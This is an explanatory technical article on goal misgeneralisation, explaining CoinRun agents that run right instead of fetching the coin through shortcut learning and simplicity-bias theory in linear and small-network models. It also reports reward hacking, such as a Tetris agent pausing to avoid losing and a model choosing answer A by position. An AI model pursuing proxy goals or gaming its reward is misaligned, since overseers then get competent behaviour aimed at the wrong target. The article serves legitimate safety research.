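# Shortcut learning and simplicity bias in solvable models as an explanation of goal misgeneralisation

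## Goal misgeneralisation and the explanation proposed for it

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained machine-learning system, usually an agent acting in an environment, stays competent outside its training situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. This can happen even when the designers rewarded the right thing, because the unintended goal, or proxy goal, coincided with the intended one in training and so also earned reward. AI safety researchers study the failure because a system that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than one that breaks down.

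One proposed explanation of goal misgeneralisation comes from the study of image classifiers. Classifiers often rely on the predictive feature that is easiest to learn, even when a harder one determines the right answer. Theorists can prove when this happens in linear models and small networks. It is still an open question how far these proofs explain the behaviour of agents and how far they only describe something similar.

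### The CoinRun experiment

The standard example comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward for what it does. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test whether agents cope with levels they have not met before. A program generates a practically unlimited supply of levels. The character starts at the far left, a single coin lies at the far right, and fixed and moving obstacles between them kill the character on contact. The agent receives a reward only for collecting the coin.

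Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps and then moved the coin to a random but reachable place. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it ran to the right-hand end of the level and collected the coin only when it happened to run into it. The first version of the paper called this an objective robustness failure, and a later version adopted the term "goal misgeneralisation".

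Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, only 3.63 points more than a script that involved no learning and cycled at random through three rightward moves (55.50%). Armstrong and colleagues think the difference plausibly comes from avoiding monsters and lava. Their paper promotes a proprietary remedy, and Armstrong is affiliated with a company, Aligned AI, but the comparison between the untreated agent and the script does not depend on the remedy.

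Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) checked this more directly in *Goal Misgeneralization*, a DeepMind paper that replicated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds. They made the coin invisible, and the agent earned almost the same reward as before, so it had been hitting the coin by accident on its way to the end of the level.

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent of the training levels. The larger this share, the less often the agents ran to the end without the coin at test time. On the published chart, 2 per cent was enough to cut the frequency to about a third. Shah and colleagues varied the range of positions where the coin could appear, and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later collected coins anywhere in the level. The network could evidently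 learn to go for the coin. An explanation therefore has to account for why agents learn to go right when no training level separates the coin from the end, and why this tendency weakens quickly once a few levels do.

"Reach the end of the level" is an imprecise description of what the agent learned instead. The agent consists of a policy, or actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates the reward still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the policy. Koch and colleagues compared these estimates on 950 images and found that they were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and that the coin had no discernible effect. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent kept running through it in all 114 cases in which it got there. The same training run had produced two proxies, "be at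 the wall" in the critic and "move right" in the actor.

The paper gives further examples, including a maze agent that kept going to the corner where the cheese used to be. In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow gem. When offered a yellow star and a red gem at test time, it almost always went for the star. The training data did not determine whether colour or shape defined the target, so the consistent preference for colour must come from the learner. In a third environment, the agent had to collect keys but was rewarded only for opening chests. It was trained where chests outnumbered keys two to one. When keys outnumbered chests, it went out of its way to collect every key. Koch and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to treat collecting keys as a proxy because keys provide a more frequent signal than the reward.

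### What counts as goal misgeneralisation

In reinforcement-learning terms, the definition compares the true reward function R with a proxy R′. In the training environments, the agent's policy is close to the best policy for each. In the new environments, it is close to the best policy for R′ but far from the best policy for R.

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation without referring to rewards or actions. Training selects a function from a family of functions by its score on the training data. Misgeneralisation of any kind becomes possible when two functions in the family both score well on these data but differ on the test data. To identify the cases that involve goals, Shah and colleagues define two terms. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if it can be made to do the task well there with little tuning compared with learning the task from scratch, for example with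 a prompt or a short period of further training. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it does the corresponding task well with no tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally.

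A language model can meet these conditions. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, with ten sample dialogues about expressions such as x + y − 3. Each sample had exactly two unknowns, and the model was supposed to ask for their values before answering. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" This behaviour fits the goal of asking at least one question before answering. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a case closer to CoinRun, in which the correct answer to every multiple-choice question in a biased training set is option A. The reward is correct for that set, and the model learns to choose option A for its position.

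Specification gaming, or reward hacking, is a different problem, in which the reward itself is wrong. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) cites an algorithm that learned to pause Tetris to avoid losing. Such a system scores well on the reward it was given. Koch and colleagues point out that a misgeneralising agent, by contrast, scores poorly on its own training reward once the situation changes. The CoinRun agent, for example, earns nothing for standing at the wall.

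Goal misgeneralisation also differs from plain incompetence. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent navigated the terrain well but followed the bot and kept collecting penalties, although it could observe them. It did far worse than a policy of random moves.

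Koch and colleagues tried to quantify this difference. They calculated how probable a path through a grid would be if it were produced by an agent pursuing a reward, and how probable it would be if it were produced by a device, meaning a fixed table that maps observations to actions. By this calculation, paths that led to the goal's old location were goal-directed with probability 0.9999, and paths that wandered and got stuck were goal-directed with probability 0.0674. The researchers constructed these paths by hand, and they concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also includes competence in its definition, requiring that the agent be "robustly capable" in the new situations, and attributes the risk to training environments that are ambiguous between goals.

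### Shortcuts and simplicity bias

The explanation based on "easy" features comes from work on classifiers. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the arrangement changed, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to classify by position instead of shape.

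Here, shape is the *core feature*, the property of the input that determines the right answer in training and afterwards. Position is a *spurious feature*, which correlates with the right answer in training but does not determine it. A *shortcut* is a decision rule built on a spurious feature, which does well in training but fails when the correlation breaks. A star at the top left would be a *conflicting case*, where the core rule and the shortcut give different answers. The fraction of such cases in training, the *conflict share* q, was zero for both the stars and moons and the original CoinRun levels. Koch and colleagues raised it by scattering some of the coins.

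Ordinary testing does not reveal a shortcut, because test pictures from the same source contain the same correlation. Geirhos and colleagues describe rules as a series of nested sets. Some rules solve the training data, fewer of them also solve new data from the same source, and of these only the intended ones also work on data from a different source. They argue that networks learn shortcuts because shortcuts seem much easier to learn, and that how easy a rule is to learn depends on the network's architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimiser. For example, they say that a convolutional network, which processes every part of a picture in the same way, could not have learned the position shortcut at all.

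*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of a training procedure to find simple functions first, or to find only simple functions. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) describes networks that learn simple functions before complex ones. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for networks that learn only the simplest features, even when more robust ones are available. A network that starts with the simple rule may still learn the core feature if training continues, but one that learns only the simplest features never will.

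Shah and colleagues count a classifier's shortcut as a misgeneralised goal. On their reading, a skin-cancer classifier that responds to the rulers in medical photographs has the goal of detecting rulers. If one accepts this, any theory of shortcuts is by definition a theory of some goal misgeneralisation, but the interesting question about agents remains unanswered. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) make a more useful distinction in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They describe shortcut learning and goal misgeneralisation as similar, but say that goal misgeneralisation concerns shortcut reward functions and not just shortcut policies.

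### Losses, gradients and policies

A model is a function f with adjustable numbers called weights. A linear model multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the products, so f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … . The *loss* is a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are on the training cases. *Gradient descent* lowers the loss in steps. Each step computes how the loss would respond to a slight change in each weight, then moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The usual variant, stochastic gradient descent, uses a small random batch of training cases at each step.

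For a yes-or-no question, let the right answer y be +1 or −1 and take the sign of f(x) as the model's answer. The *squared loss*, (f(x) − y)², is zero when f(x) equals y and grows as f(x) moves away from y in either direction, so it penalises even a correct answer if the output overshoots the target. The *margin*, m = y·f(x), measures how far the prediction lies on the correct side of the decision boundary and is negative for a wrong answer. The *logistic loss*, log(1 + e^(−m)), keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches zero, but its slope shrinks. The size of the slope is 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and below 0.01 at a margin of 5, so cases with a large margin hardly change the weights. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point informally about cross-entropy, the general form of this loss, writing that it encourages networks to stop learning once they have a simple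 predictor.

A *ReLU network* passes the input through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The resulting function is made of many linear pieces joined at kinks, so it can represent boundaries that a linear model cannot.

In reinforcement learning, there is no right answer to compare an output with. A policy gives each possible action a probability in each situation. *Policy gradient* methods let the agent play, record how much reward followed each action, and change the weights so that actions followed by more reward become more probable. Koch and colleagues used one of these methods. An important difference from classification is that the agent's behaviour determines which situations it learns from.

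### The explanation in four steps

Armstrong and colleagues give the boldest version of the explanation, which is that the training data do not determine the intended goal and the AI selects the simplest goal compatible with them. Koch and colleagues are more careful and list factors that make a proxy more likely, including being simpler than the true reward, giving more frequent signals, or being easier to predict. The explanation makes four claims, each of which could be false even if the others are true.

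1. Two rules, one built on the core feature and one on a spurious feature, fit the training cases almost equally well.
2. Training favours the easier of the two.
3. The favoured rule steers competent behaviour in new situations.
4. "Easier" can be measured beforehand, so that the outcome can be predicted.

The claim about fit has the strongest support. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of it for reinforcement learning. If the total reward in each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly loses nothing on levels without conflict and at most 1 on a conflicting level. Its average shortfall in training is therefore at most q, the fraction of training levels that are conflicting. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best, this policy is acceptable whenever q is no larger than ε. It can still do badly on the true goal when deployed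 where conflicting levels are common. The theorem establishes that such a policy exists among the acceptable ones, but not that training will find it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they did not model the learner's preferences.

The ambiguity alone can cause a failure, without any preference for simplicity. In a toy example by Shah and colleagues, a program uses a customer's past flight choices to infer the weights she gives to cost, number of stops and night travel. The true weights are (−1, −5, −3), so she dislikes all three. The weights (1, −5, 2) fit her past choices equally well, because she chose the non-stop flight each time. If the program happens to infer these weights instead, it will later book her an expensive night flight.

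Without the claim that training favours the easier rule, the explanation shows only that goal misgeneralisation is possible, not that it is likely. For CoinRun, this claim is a hypothesis. Koch and colleagues suppose that the agent learns to run to the end of the level because always moving right is a simple pattern of action. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the idea of goal misgeneralisation does not predict which of two goals training will produce, and say that a better understanding of the learner's inductive biases might.

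The coin is also simple, which is a problem for this explanation. Koch and colleagues note that a simple visual feature, the yellow coin, would have identified the true reward. "Go to the coin" is easy when measured by what the agent must see, but "go right" is easier when measured by what it must do. Anyone who chooses the measure after seeing the result can explain any result. Fixing the measure in advance avoids this problem, and a suitable measure exists for artificial data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) defines the simplicity of a feature as the number of linear pieces that a classifier needs to get the best accuracy from that feature alone. Networks trained on data with one simple feature and several more complex ones then relied exclusively on the simple one. None of the CoinRun studies gives a comparable count for the coin and the wall.

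A *solvable model* is a learning problem small or regular enough that theorists can derive the result of training, or its whole course, mathematically. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) compares such models to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which physicists use to build intuition about much messier systems. Its example is the deep linear network, a stack of linear layers without ReLU units. This network's equations can be solved in special cases, yet it retains many typical behaviours of deep learning.

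In a solvable model of shortcuts, step 1 is an assumption, because the theorist constructs data with a core and a spurious feature and sets q. The theorist can then derive step 2 and the conditions under which it fails. Step 4 holds inside the model, because a proof requires "easy" to be a definite quantity, but someone still has to find the matching quantity in a game like CoinRun. A model of classification cannot address step 3, because its output is a single label and there is no further behaviour to steer. Step 3 requires a tractable model of an agent that acts, with training that leaves open which of two goals the agent will carry over into new situations.

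## Linear models: when the spurious feature gets the weight

A linear model is the simplest learner that can learn a shortcut instead of the core rule. It has no hidden layers or nonlinearities, so the shortcut and the core rule differ only in which inputs receive weight. A feature is "easy" for a linear model if a small weight on it changes the output a lot.

### A regression with two features

Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the core feature equal the label. The spurious feature is +k or −k, and its sign matches the label except in a fraction q of the training cases, called the conflicting cases. Its correlation with the label is therefore c = 1 − 2q. In this model, c measures the feature's *predictivity*, or how reliably it indicates the right answer in the training data. The size k measures its *availability*, or how easily a given learner can extract it from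 the input.

The model's output is f = w₁ · (core feature) + w₂ · (spurious feature). *Ridge regression* chooses the weights that minimise the average squared loss plus a penalty on large weights:

average of (f − y)² + r(w₁² + w₂²)

The number r is the effective penalty. It can come from a term that the designer adds on purpose, but other features of training can have the same effect. Setting the derivative for each weight to zero gives two equations:

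(1 + r)w₁ + kc·w₂ = 1

kc·w₁ + (k² + r)w₂ = kc

Their solution is

w₁ = (k²(1 − c²) + r)/D and k·w₂ = rck²/D, where D = (1 + r)(k² + r) − c²k².

The product k·w₂ is the spurious contribution, the amount by which the spurious feature moves the output. When the two features agree, the margin is w₁ + k·w₂. On a conflicting case it is w₁ − k·w₂, so the model errs there when the spurious contribution is larger than the core weight. This happens when

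k²(rc − (1 − c²)) > r.

The table gives four examples with c = 0.9, which means that 5 per cent of the training cases are conflicting.

| Size k | Penalty r | Core weight | Spurious contribution | Answer on conflicting cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | right |
| 2 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.53 | wrong |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.28 | right |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | right |

The core feature determines the label in every row, and the spurious feature's predictiveness is the same from row to row. The rows differ in the penalty for using each feature. To move the output by an amount a, the core feature needs a weight of a, which adds a penalty of ra². The spurious feature needs a weight of only a/k, which adds ra²/k². At k = 2 its penalty is a quarter as large, and when r = 1 this reduction outweighs the extra errors on 5 per cent of the cases.

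If rc ≤ 1 − c², the model gets conflicting cases right no matter how large the spurious feature's size k is. For c = 0.9, this holds for any penalty r below about 0.21.

Without conflicting cases in training, as in the original CoinRun levels, this protection disappears. At q = 0 the core weight is 1/(1 + k² + r) and the spurious contribution is k²/(1 + k² + r), so the spurious contribution is k² times the core weight for any positive penalty. If k is greater than 1, the model will fail on every later conflicting case. With no penalty, the data do not determine the two values, because any core weight and spurious contribution that add up to 1 fit perfectly.

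The model also reproduces the finding that a few conflicting cases can change the outcome. With k = 2 and r = 1, the answer on conflicting cases is correct once q exceeds about 14 per cent. With r = 0.1, about 2 per cent is enough, the same share that made a large difference in CoinRun. This agreement would be evidence for the model only if someone had measured k and r for CoinRun beforehand, because a suitable choice of k and r can put the threshold almost anywhere.

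A feature that appears in many inputs at once has the same advantage as a feature scaled up by k, so the advantage is not just a result of the choice of units, which rescaling the inputs would remove. If a background colour shows in M pixels and each pixel has its own weight, ridge regression treats the colour like a single feature of size √M. In CoinRun, the agent kept running through a permeable wall, so its actor did not need the wall to decide where to go. Comparing the pixel counts of the coin and the wall therefore does not explain its behaviour. "Always move right" requires no visual feature, and it has no equivalent in the two-feature model, where a constant output is useless because both labels are equally common.

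### Regression with many features

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analyses ridge regression on inputs with many coordinates. Each input has a core part, such as a boat, and a spurious part, such as the blue background behind it. Both parts have d coordinates. The label is a linear function of the core part plus random noise, and the model is trained on n examples.

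To measure how much a trained model relies on the spurious part, they combine the background of one example with the core part of another, unrelated one, such as a truck in front of the blue background. The measure C is the covariance between the model's output on this combination and the label of the example that supplied the background. A model that ignores backgrounds has C = 0. If C is positive, the background alone pushes the output towards "boat". In the two-feature example, C is c times the spurious contribution. At a penalty of 1, this gives C = 0.25 for k = 1 and C = 0.48 for k = 2.

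The measure also gives a lower bound on the model's loss when the correlation no longer holds. If outputs and labels have mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared loss on the recombined inputs is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²).

Without a penalty, the expected value of C is zero. When there are enough examples to determine all 2d weights, the least-squares solution equals the true weights plus an error that depends only on the label noise. The true weights on the spurious part are zero, and the noise is unrelated to the background. Bombari and Mondelli also prove that C is small in any single training run when n is much larger than d.

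With a penalty λ, C is generally not zero. For large n and d, it is close to the value that ridge regression would produce with unlimited data and a different penalty, τ, which satisfies

1 − λ/τ = (1/n) · tr((Σ + τI)⁻¹Σ).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, I is the identity matrix and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. τ corresponds to r in the two-feature example. It is never smaller than λ, and when n exceeds 2d it is at most λ/(1 − 2d/n). With twice as many examples as weights, the effective penalty can be up to double the one the designer chose. Having less data therefore strengthens the effective penalty.

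Bombari and Mondelli then give upper bounds on C that depend on two properties of the data:

- The largest eigenvalue of the spurious part's covariance matrix is the variance along the direction in which this part varies most. They use it to express simplicity. The pixels of a plain background change together from picture to picture, so a few directions account for most of the variance. A larger eigenvalue raises the bound.
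- The Schur complement is the covariance that remains in the spurious part once the core part is known. If its smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, the core part nearly determines some aspect of the background, and the two are hard to tell apart. A smaller eigenvalue raises the bound. In the two-feature example, the Schur complement is k²(1 − c²), which is the term that keeps the core weight up when the penalty is small.

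An upper bound can only guarantee that reliance is low, so the evidence that reliance rises comes from experiments. Bombari and Mondelli took photographs of boats and trucks from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and whitened the backgrounds to different degrees, which spreads their variance more evenly over all directions. They divided the largest eigenvalue by the total variance so that the size of the pattern would not affect the comparison. C rose with this ratio. This supports the claim that one can measure "easier" before training, at least for a linear model and a background whose location in the picture is known.

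Relying on the background can also improve the ordinary test score. Some penalty is useful because it stops the model from fitting label noise, and a blue background helps as long as most boats in the test set also have one. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty with the lowest ordinary test loss lies in a range where C is positive and still increasing. The proof assumes that the core coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that n is sufficiently large compared with d. Under these conditions, a designer who tunes the penalty on data from the training distribution will choose a model that uses the shortcut.

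Neural networks rely on spurious features even when nobody adds a penalty. Bombari and Mondelli found this in a two-layer ReLU network trained on coloured digits and on the boats and trucks, and they explain it with a *random-features* model. This is a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random initial weights, so that training adjusts only the second layer. They prove that when the network is much wider than the number of examples, its predictions approach those of linear regression with the penalty

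λ̃ = 2μ̃²d/(μ₁²n) + 2dλ/(μ₁²p).

In this formula, p is the number of random features, μ₁ measures the linear part of the activation function (the non-linear step in each unit) and μ̃ measures the rest. The first term stays positive when λ is zero. It arises because the non-linear part of the random features differs for every training example. This part adds roughly the same constant to each example's similarity with itself and almost nothing to its similarity with the others, which is how a ridge penalty changes the equations.

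In a simulation with d = 400 and n = 2,000, the S-shaped tanh activation gave an effective penalty of about 0.05 and a clearly positive C without any explicit penalty. A nearly linear activation gave an effective penalty of about 0.005 and a C close to zero. The formula contains the ratio d/n, so the effective penalty shrinks as the number of examples grows.

### Logistic loss and the largest margin

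The logistic loss contains no penalty on weights, but gradient descent adds a preference for small ones. If a linear rule classifies every training case correctly, doubling its weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so the weights keep growing and only their direction converges. Late in training, a case with margin m contributes about e^(−m) to the loss. A case with a margin of 5 contributes about 150 times as much as one with a margin of 10, so nearly all of the gradient comes from the cases with the smallest margins. Each step turns the weights to raise these margins.

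In the limit, gradient descent converges to the *max-margin* direction, which makes the smallest margin on any training case as large as possible for a given size of the weights. Equivalently, this is the direction of the weights with the smallest sum of squares that give every training case a margin of at least 1. Soudry and colleagues proved this in 2018 for linear models trained with plain gradient descent. Other optimisers can converge to a different direction.

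For the two-feature data, the max-margin solution is the smallest pair of weights that satisfies w₁ + k·w₂ ≥ 1 for the agreeing cases and w₁ − k·w₂ ≥ 1 for the conflicting ones. This gives w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. A single conflicting case is therefore enough to remove the spurious feature, no matter how large or predictive that feature is. If there are no conflicting cases, only the first condition applies, and the weight splits in the ratio k² to 1, as in ridge regression with a tiny penalty.

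Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, start from this result, which is puzzling because real classifiers use spurious features even when conflicting cases are present. They study only tasks that should be easy, where the core features determine the label perfectly and a linear boundary separates the classes. The spurious feature takes only two values and, among cases with the same label, is independent of the core features. These restrictions rule out the more obvious causes of failure, such as a noisy core feature that the spurious one supplements. They find two remaining causes, which they call statistical skew and geometric skew.

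#### Statistical skew

Statistical skew arises because training stops after a finite time. Nagarajan and colleagues solve the two-feature case with k = 1 for the exponential loss e^(−m), which behaves much like the logistic loss once margins are large. Let training start from zero weights and proceed in infinitely small steps for a time t. Then

w₁ + w₂ = ln(1 + 2(1 − q)t) and w₁ − w₂ = ln(1 + 2qt).

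The core weight grows like the logarithm of t, while the spurious weight rises towards ½ ln((1 − q)/q), which is about 1.47 for q = 0.05. The spurious feature's share of the output therefore falls to zero, but very slowly. At t = 1,000 the spurious weight is 24 per cent of the core weight, and at t = 1,000,000 it is still 11 per cent.

The spurious feature gets this weight at the start, when every case has the same loss and the agreeing cases outnumber the conflicting ones. By the time the conflicting cases dominate the gradient, the gradient is tiny. In this example w₁ − w₂ is always positive, so the model never gets a conflicting case wrong, but it could make mistakes if the spurious feature becomes larger at test time.

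Nagarajan and colleagues tested whether the effect also occurs in neural networks. They built a control dataset containing each image twice, once with a spurious feature that matched the label and once with one that did not. They copied the matching images until there were ten for every non-matching one. Copying does not change which points a boundary must separate, so the max-margin solution stays the same. Networks trained on the unbalanced set still relied more on the spurious feature, for both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

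For a larger spurious feature, the early phase can produce actual errors. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, compare how fast the core and spurious features begin to affect the output. They consider very wide networks, whose training one can describe by a fixed measure of similarity between examples. They assume that separate parts of the network process the core and spurious features, and they assign the features strengths β_c and β_s. At the start, the core margin grows at the rate β_c/2 and the spurious one at β_s(1 − 2q)/2. If

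β_s(1 − 2q) > β_c,

the loss on conflicting cases at first rises above its initial value of log 2, while the loss on the other cases falls.

The two-feature linear model fits these assumptions, with strengths of 1 and k², so the condition becomes k²c > 1. For c = 0.9, this is true for k = 2 but not for k = 1. Ridge regression approaches the same condition as the penalty becomes very large, because a heavily penalised model has weights nearly proportional to each feature's covariance with the label. These covariances are 1 for the core feature and kc for the spurious one. The first gradient step from zero weights produces the same proportions, so stopping early and penalising strongly favour the same features.

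Fazla and Hashemi also tracked an image network on Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds that mostly appear on matching backgrounds. The network's response to the background alone settled much faster than its response to the bird alone, but their theorem covers only an initial period of unspecified length. An early lead can also slow the learning of the core feature, an effect called gradient starvation, but we cannot detect this by comparing starting speeds. In the two-feature model under exponential loss, the spurious contribution never exceeds ½ ln((1 − q)/q), whatever k is, while the core weight keeps growing. The core feature therefore eventually outweighs the spurious one, and the model gets the conflicting cases right.

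#### Geometric skew

Geometric skew remains even if training continues forever. To define it, Nagarajan and colleagues ignore the spurious feature and ask how large the weights on the remaining inputs must be to give every case in a set a margin of at least 1. Let κ be the size needed for the conflicting cases alone divided by the size needed for all training cases. In the two-feature model κ is 1, because the core feature has the same value in all cases with the same label. In real data κ is usually much smaller than 1, because a handful of images is easier to separate than a large collection. The necessary weights grew with the number of images for both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Nagarajan and colleagues take this growth as given and only suggest that it occurs because larger samples include rarer and harder images.

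When κ is small, there is a cheap way to fit the data. A weight on the spurious feature takes care of the agreeing cases, and small weights on the other inputs correct the few conflicting ones. The max-margin solution uses this combination because it needs smaller weights overall. For a spurious feature of size 1, and leaving out correction terms that are small when the core rule requires large weights, its weight lies between two limits:

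1 − 2√κ ≤ w₂ ≤ 1/κ − 1.

At κ = 0.01 the spurious feature's weight is at least 0.8, so flipping that feature lowers the margin by at least 1.6, enough to turn a margin of 1 into an error. At κ = 0.9 the weight is at most 0.11. Rarer conflicts make κ smaller, so the theorem also explains why Nagarajan and colleagues saw a max-margin digit classifier gradually lose accuracy as they strengthened the correlation in training.

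On these easy tasks, linear models do not rely on the spurious feature when the training data has neither skew. Nagarajan and colleagues do not claim that the two skews account for every failure of deep networks on harder tasks.

### Fitting the exceptions with noise

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show how easily geometric skew can arise. They add coordinates of random noise to the two-feature data, for a total of d inputs. The core feature still equals the label, so a weight on that input alone would classify every example correctly, in training and afterwards.

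They trained a linear classifier with the logistic loss on 1,000 examples, with d = 300, k = 10 and a conflict share of 10 per cent. It classified all the training examples correctly. On test data in which 90 per cent of the cases were conflicting, its accuracy stayed below 40 per cent, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. The training loss had fallen to about 10⁻⁹, so the optimiser was not stuck at a poor solution. The classifier was right on about 90 per cent of new agreeing cases and about 30 per cent of new conflicting ones.

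The classifier fits the conflicting training cases using their noise. It can do this by multiplying each conflicting case's noise vector by its label and using a small multiple of the sum as the weights on the noise inputs. Each conflicting case has its own term in the sum, which raises its margin by an amount proportional to d. An agreeing case has no term in the sum, so its margin changes only at random, by an amount proportional to √d. When d is large, the classifier can therefore correct all the conflicting cases while hardly changing the margins of the others.

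The squared size of these noise weights is roughly proportional to qn/d, the number of conflicting cases divided by the number of inputs. The weight on the spurious feature costs little because k is large. Together they can be cheaper than a full weight on the core feature. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution gives more influence to the spurious feature than to the core feature, with high probability, under these conditions:

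- There are enough training examples, and fewer than a tenth of them are conflicting.
- d is at least a constant times qn·log(3n).
- k is greater than a constant times √(d/(qn)).

The theorem does not specify the constants, so it cannot give the exact tipping point for a particular dataset. It does show that if conflicting cases are rare enough, the model can rely on the shortcut even when it has fewer weights than training examples (d < n). This matters because many explanations attribute shortcuts to *over-parameterisation*, which means having more adjustable weights than are necessary to fit the training data perfectly.

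The noise in a new case is unrelated to the noise in the training cases, so it no longer corrects the mistake. On new conflicting cases, the margin is negative on average and the classifier does no better than chance. The perfect training score hides the fact that the classifier has, in effect, learned a rule plus a list of exceptions.

### Over-parameterised models and memorised exceptions

More parameters can still make the problem worse. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied the size of image classifiers and measured the error in the worst group, where a group is a combination of label and spurious attribute. One dataset was CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which most blonde people are women. During training, they gave the rare groups more weight in the loss.

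The smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6 per cent on new photographs. Large networks that fitted the training set perfectly had a worst-group error above 60 per cent, although their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, the best model had 90 random features and a worst-group error of 26.6 per cent, compared with at least 42.4 per cent for models that fitted the training set perfectly. Models of every size had high worst-group error without the extra weight on rare groups.

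The linear model that Sagawa and colleagues use to explain this differs from the one by Puli and colleagues because its core feature is noisy. A model that uses only the core feature therefore has to memorise a constant fraction of the n training cases through the noise inputs, while a model that uses a cleaner spurious feature has to memorise only the qn conflicting cases. Memorising a case requires weight on its noise vector. With many noise inputs, the vectors of different cases are nearly at right angles, so the squared sizes of the necessary weights add up. The total grows in proportion to n for the core rule and to qn for the shortcut. If q is small, the max-margin solution is the shortcut with its memorised exceptions.

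Sagawa and colleagues prove that a sufficiently over-parameterised model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds under extreme conditions, one of which is that the spurious feature conflicts with the label in no more than 1 in 2,001 examples. Their simulations are less extreme. With 3,000 examples, 10 per cent of them conflicting, and a core feature with 100 times the noise variance of the spurious one, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5 per cent, while large models levelled off at around 55 per cent. When they replaced the spurious features with uninformative noise, or made conflicting and agreeing examples equally common, larger models no longer did worse.

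This account also explains why giving rare groups extra weight did not help the large models. Multiplying a case's loss by a constant has no effect on the max-margin solution, which depends only on which cases are present. Removing agreeing cases until the groups are equal in size does change the solution, because a model using the core rule then has fewer cases to memorise. On CelebA this meant discarding 96.6 per cent of the photographs, yet a large network trained on the rest had a worst-group error of 15.1 per cent, and its average error was about the same as that of the best small network.

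The CoinRun agents do not fit this pattern. A classifier that memorises its exceptions does no better on new conflicting cases. But training on a few levels with a randomly placed coin changed the agents' behaviour in new levels too, so they must have learned something from those levels that applied elsewhere. Memorising exceptions provably can lead linear classifiers to rely on shortcuts, but it probably does not explain why CoinRun agents ignore the coin.

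### Why regression and classification differ

Without a penalty, linear regression learns no spurious correlation on average, while linear classification can learn a strong one even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly. This happens because the two losses have different criteria for a perfect fit.

The squared loss reaches zero only if every output equals its label, so every margin must be exactly 1. In the data of Puli and colleagues, this gives n equations for d weights. When n is larger than d, the only solution is a weight of 1 on the core feature and zero on everything else. Puli and colleagues prove that the same holds for any common margin b, with the core weight equal to b. The combination of shortcut and noise gives different cases different margins, so it is not a solution. With label noise there is no exact fit, but the least-squares solution is still unique, and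 its errors are not systematically related to the spurious feature.

The logistic loss approaches zero as long as every margin grows without bound, and the margins need not be equal. Many weight directions satisfy this condition, even when there are more examples than weights. Which one gradient descent finds depends on the size of the weights, so size affects the solution as it does in ridge regression with a vanishing penalty. In regression with more examples than weights, a vanishing penalty has no such effect because the data already determine the weights.

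Regression therefore protects against the shortcut only when there is enough data. When there are more weights than examples, many sets of weights reach zero squared loss, and gradient descent from zero weights finds the smallest of them. Unpenalised regression can then use the shortcut too, as Bombari and Mondelli found for random features.

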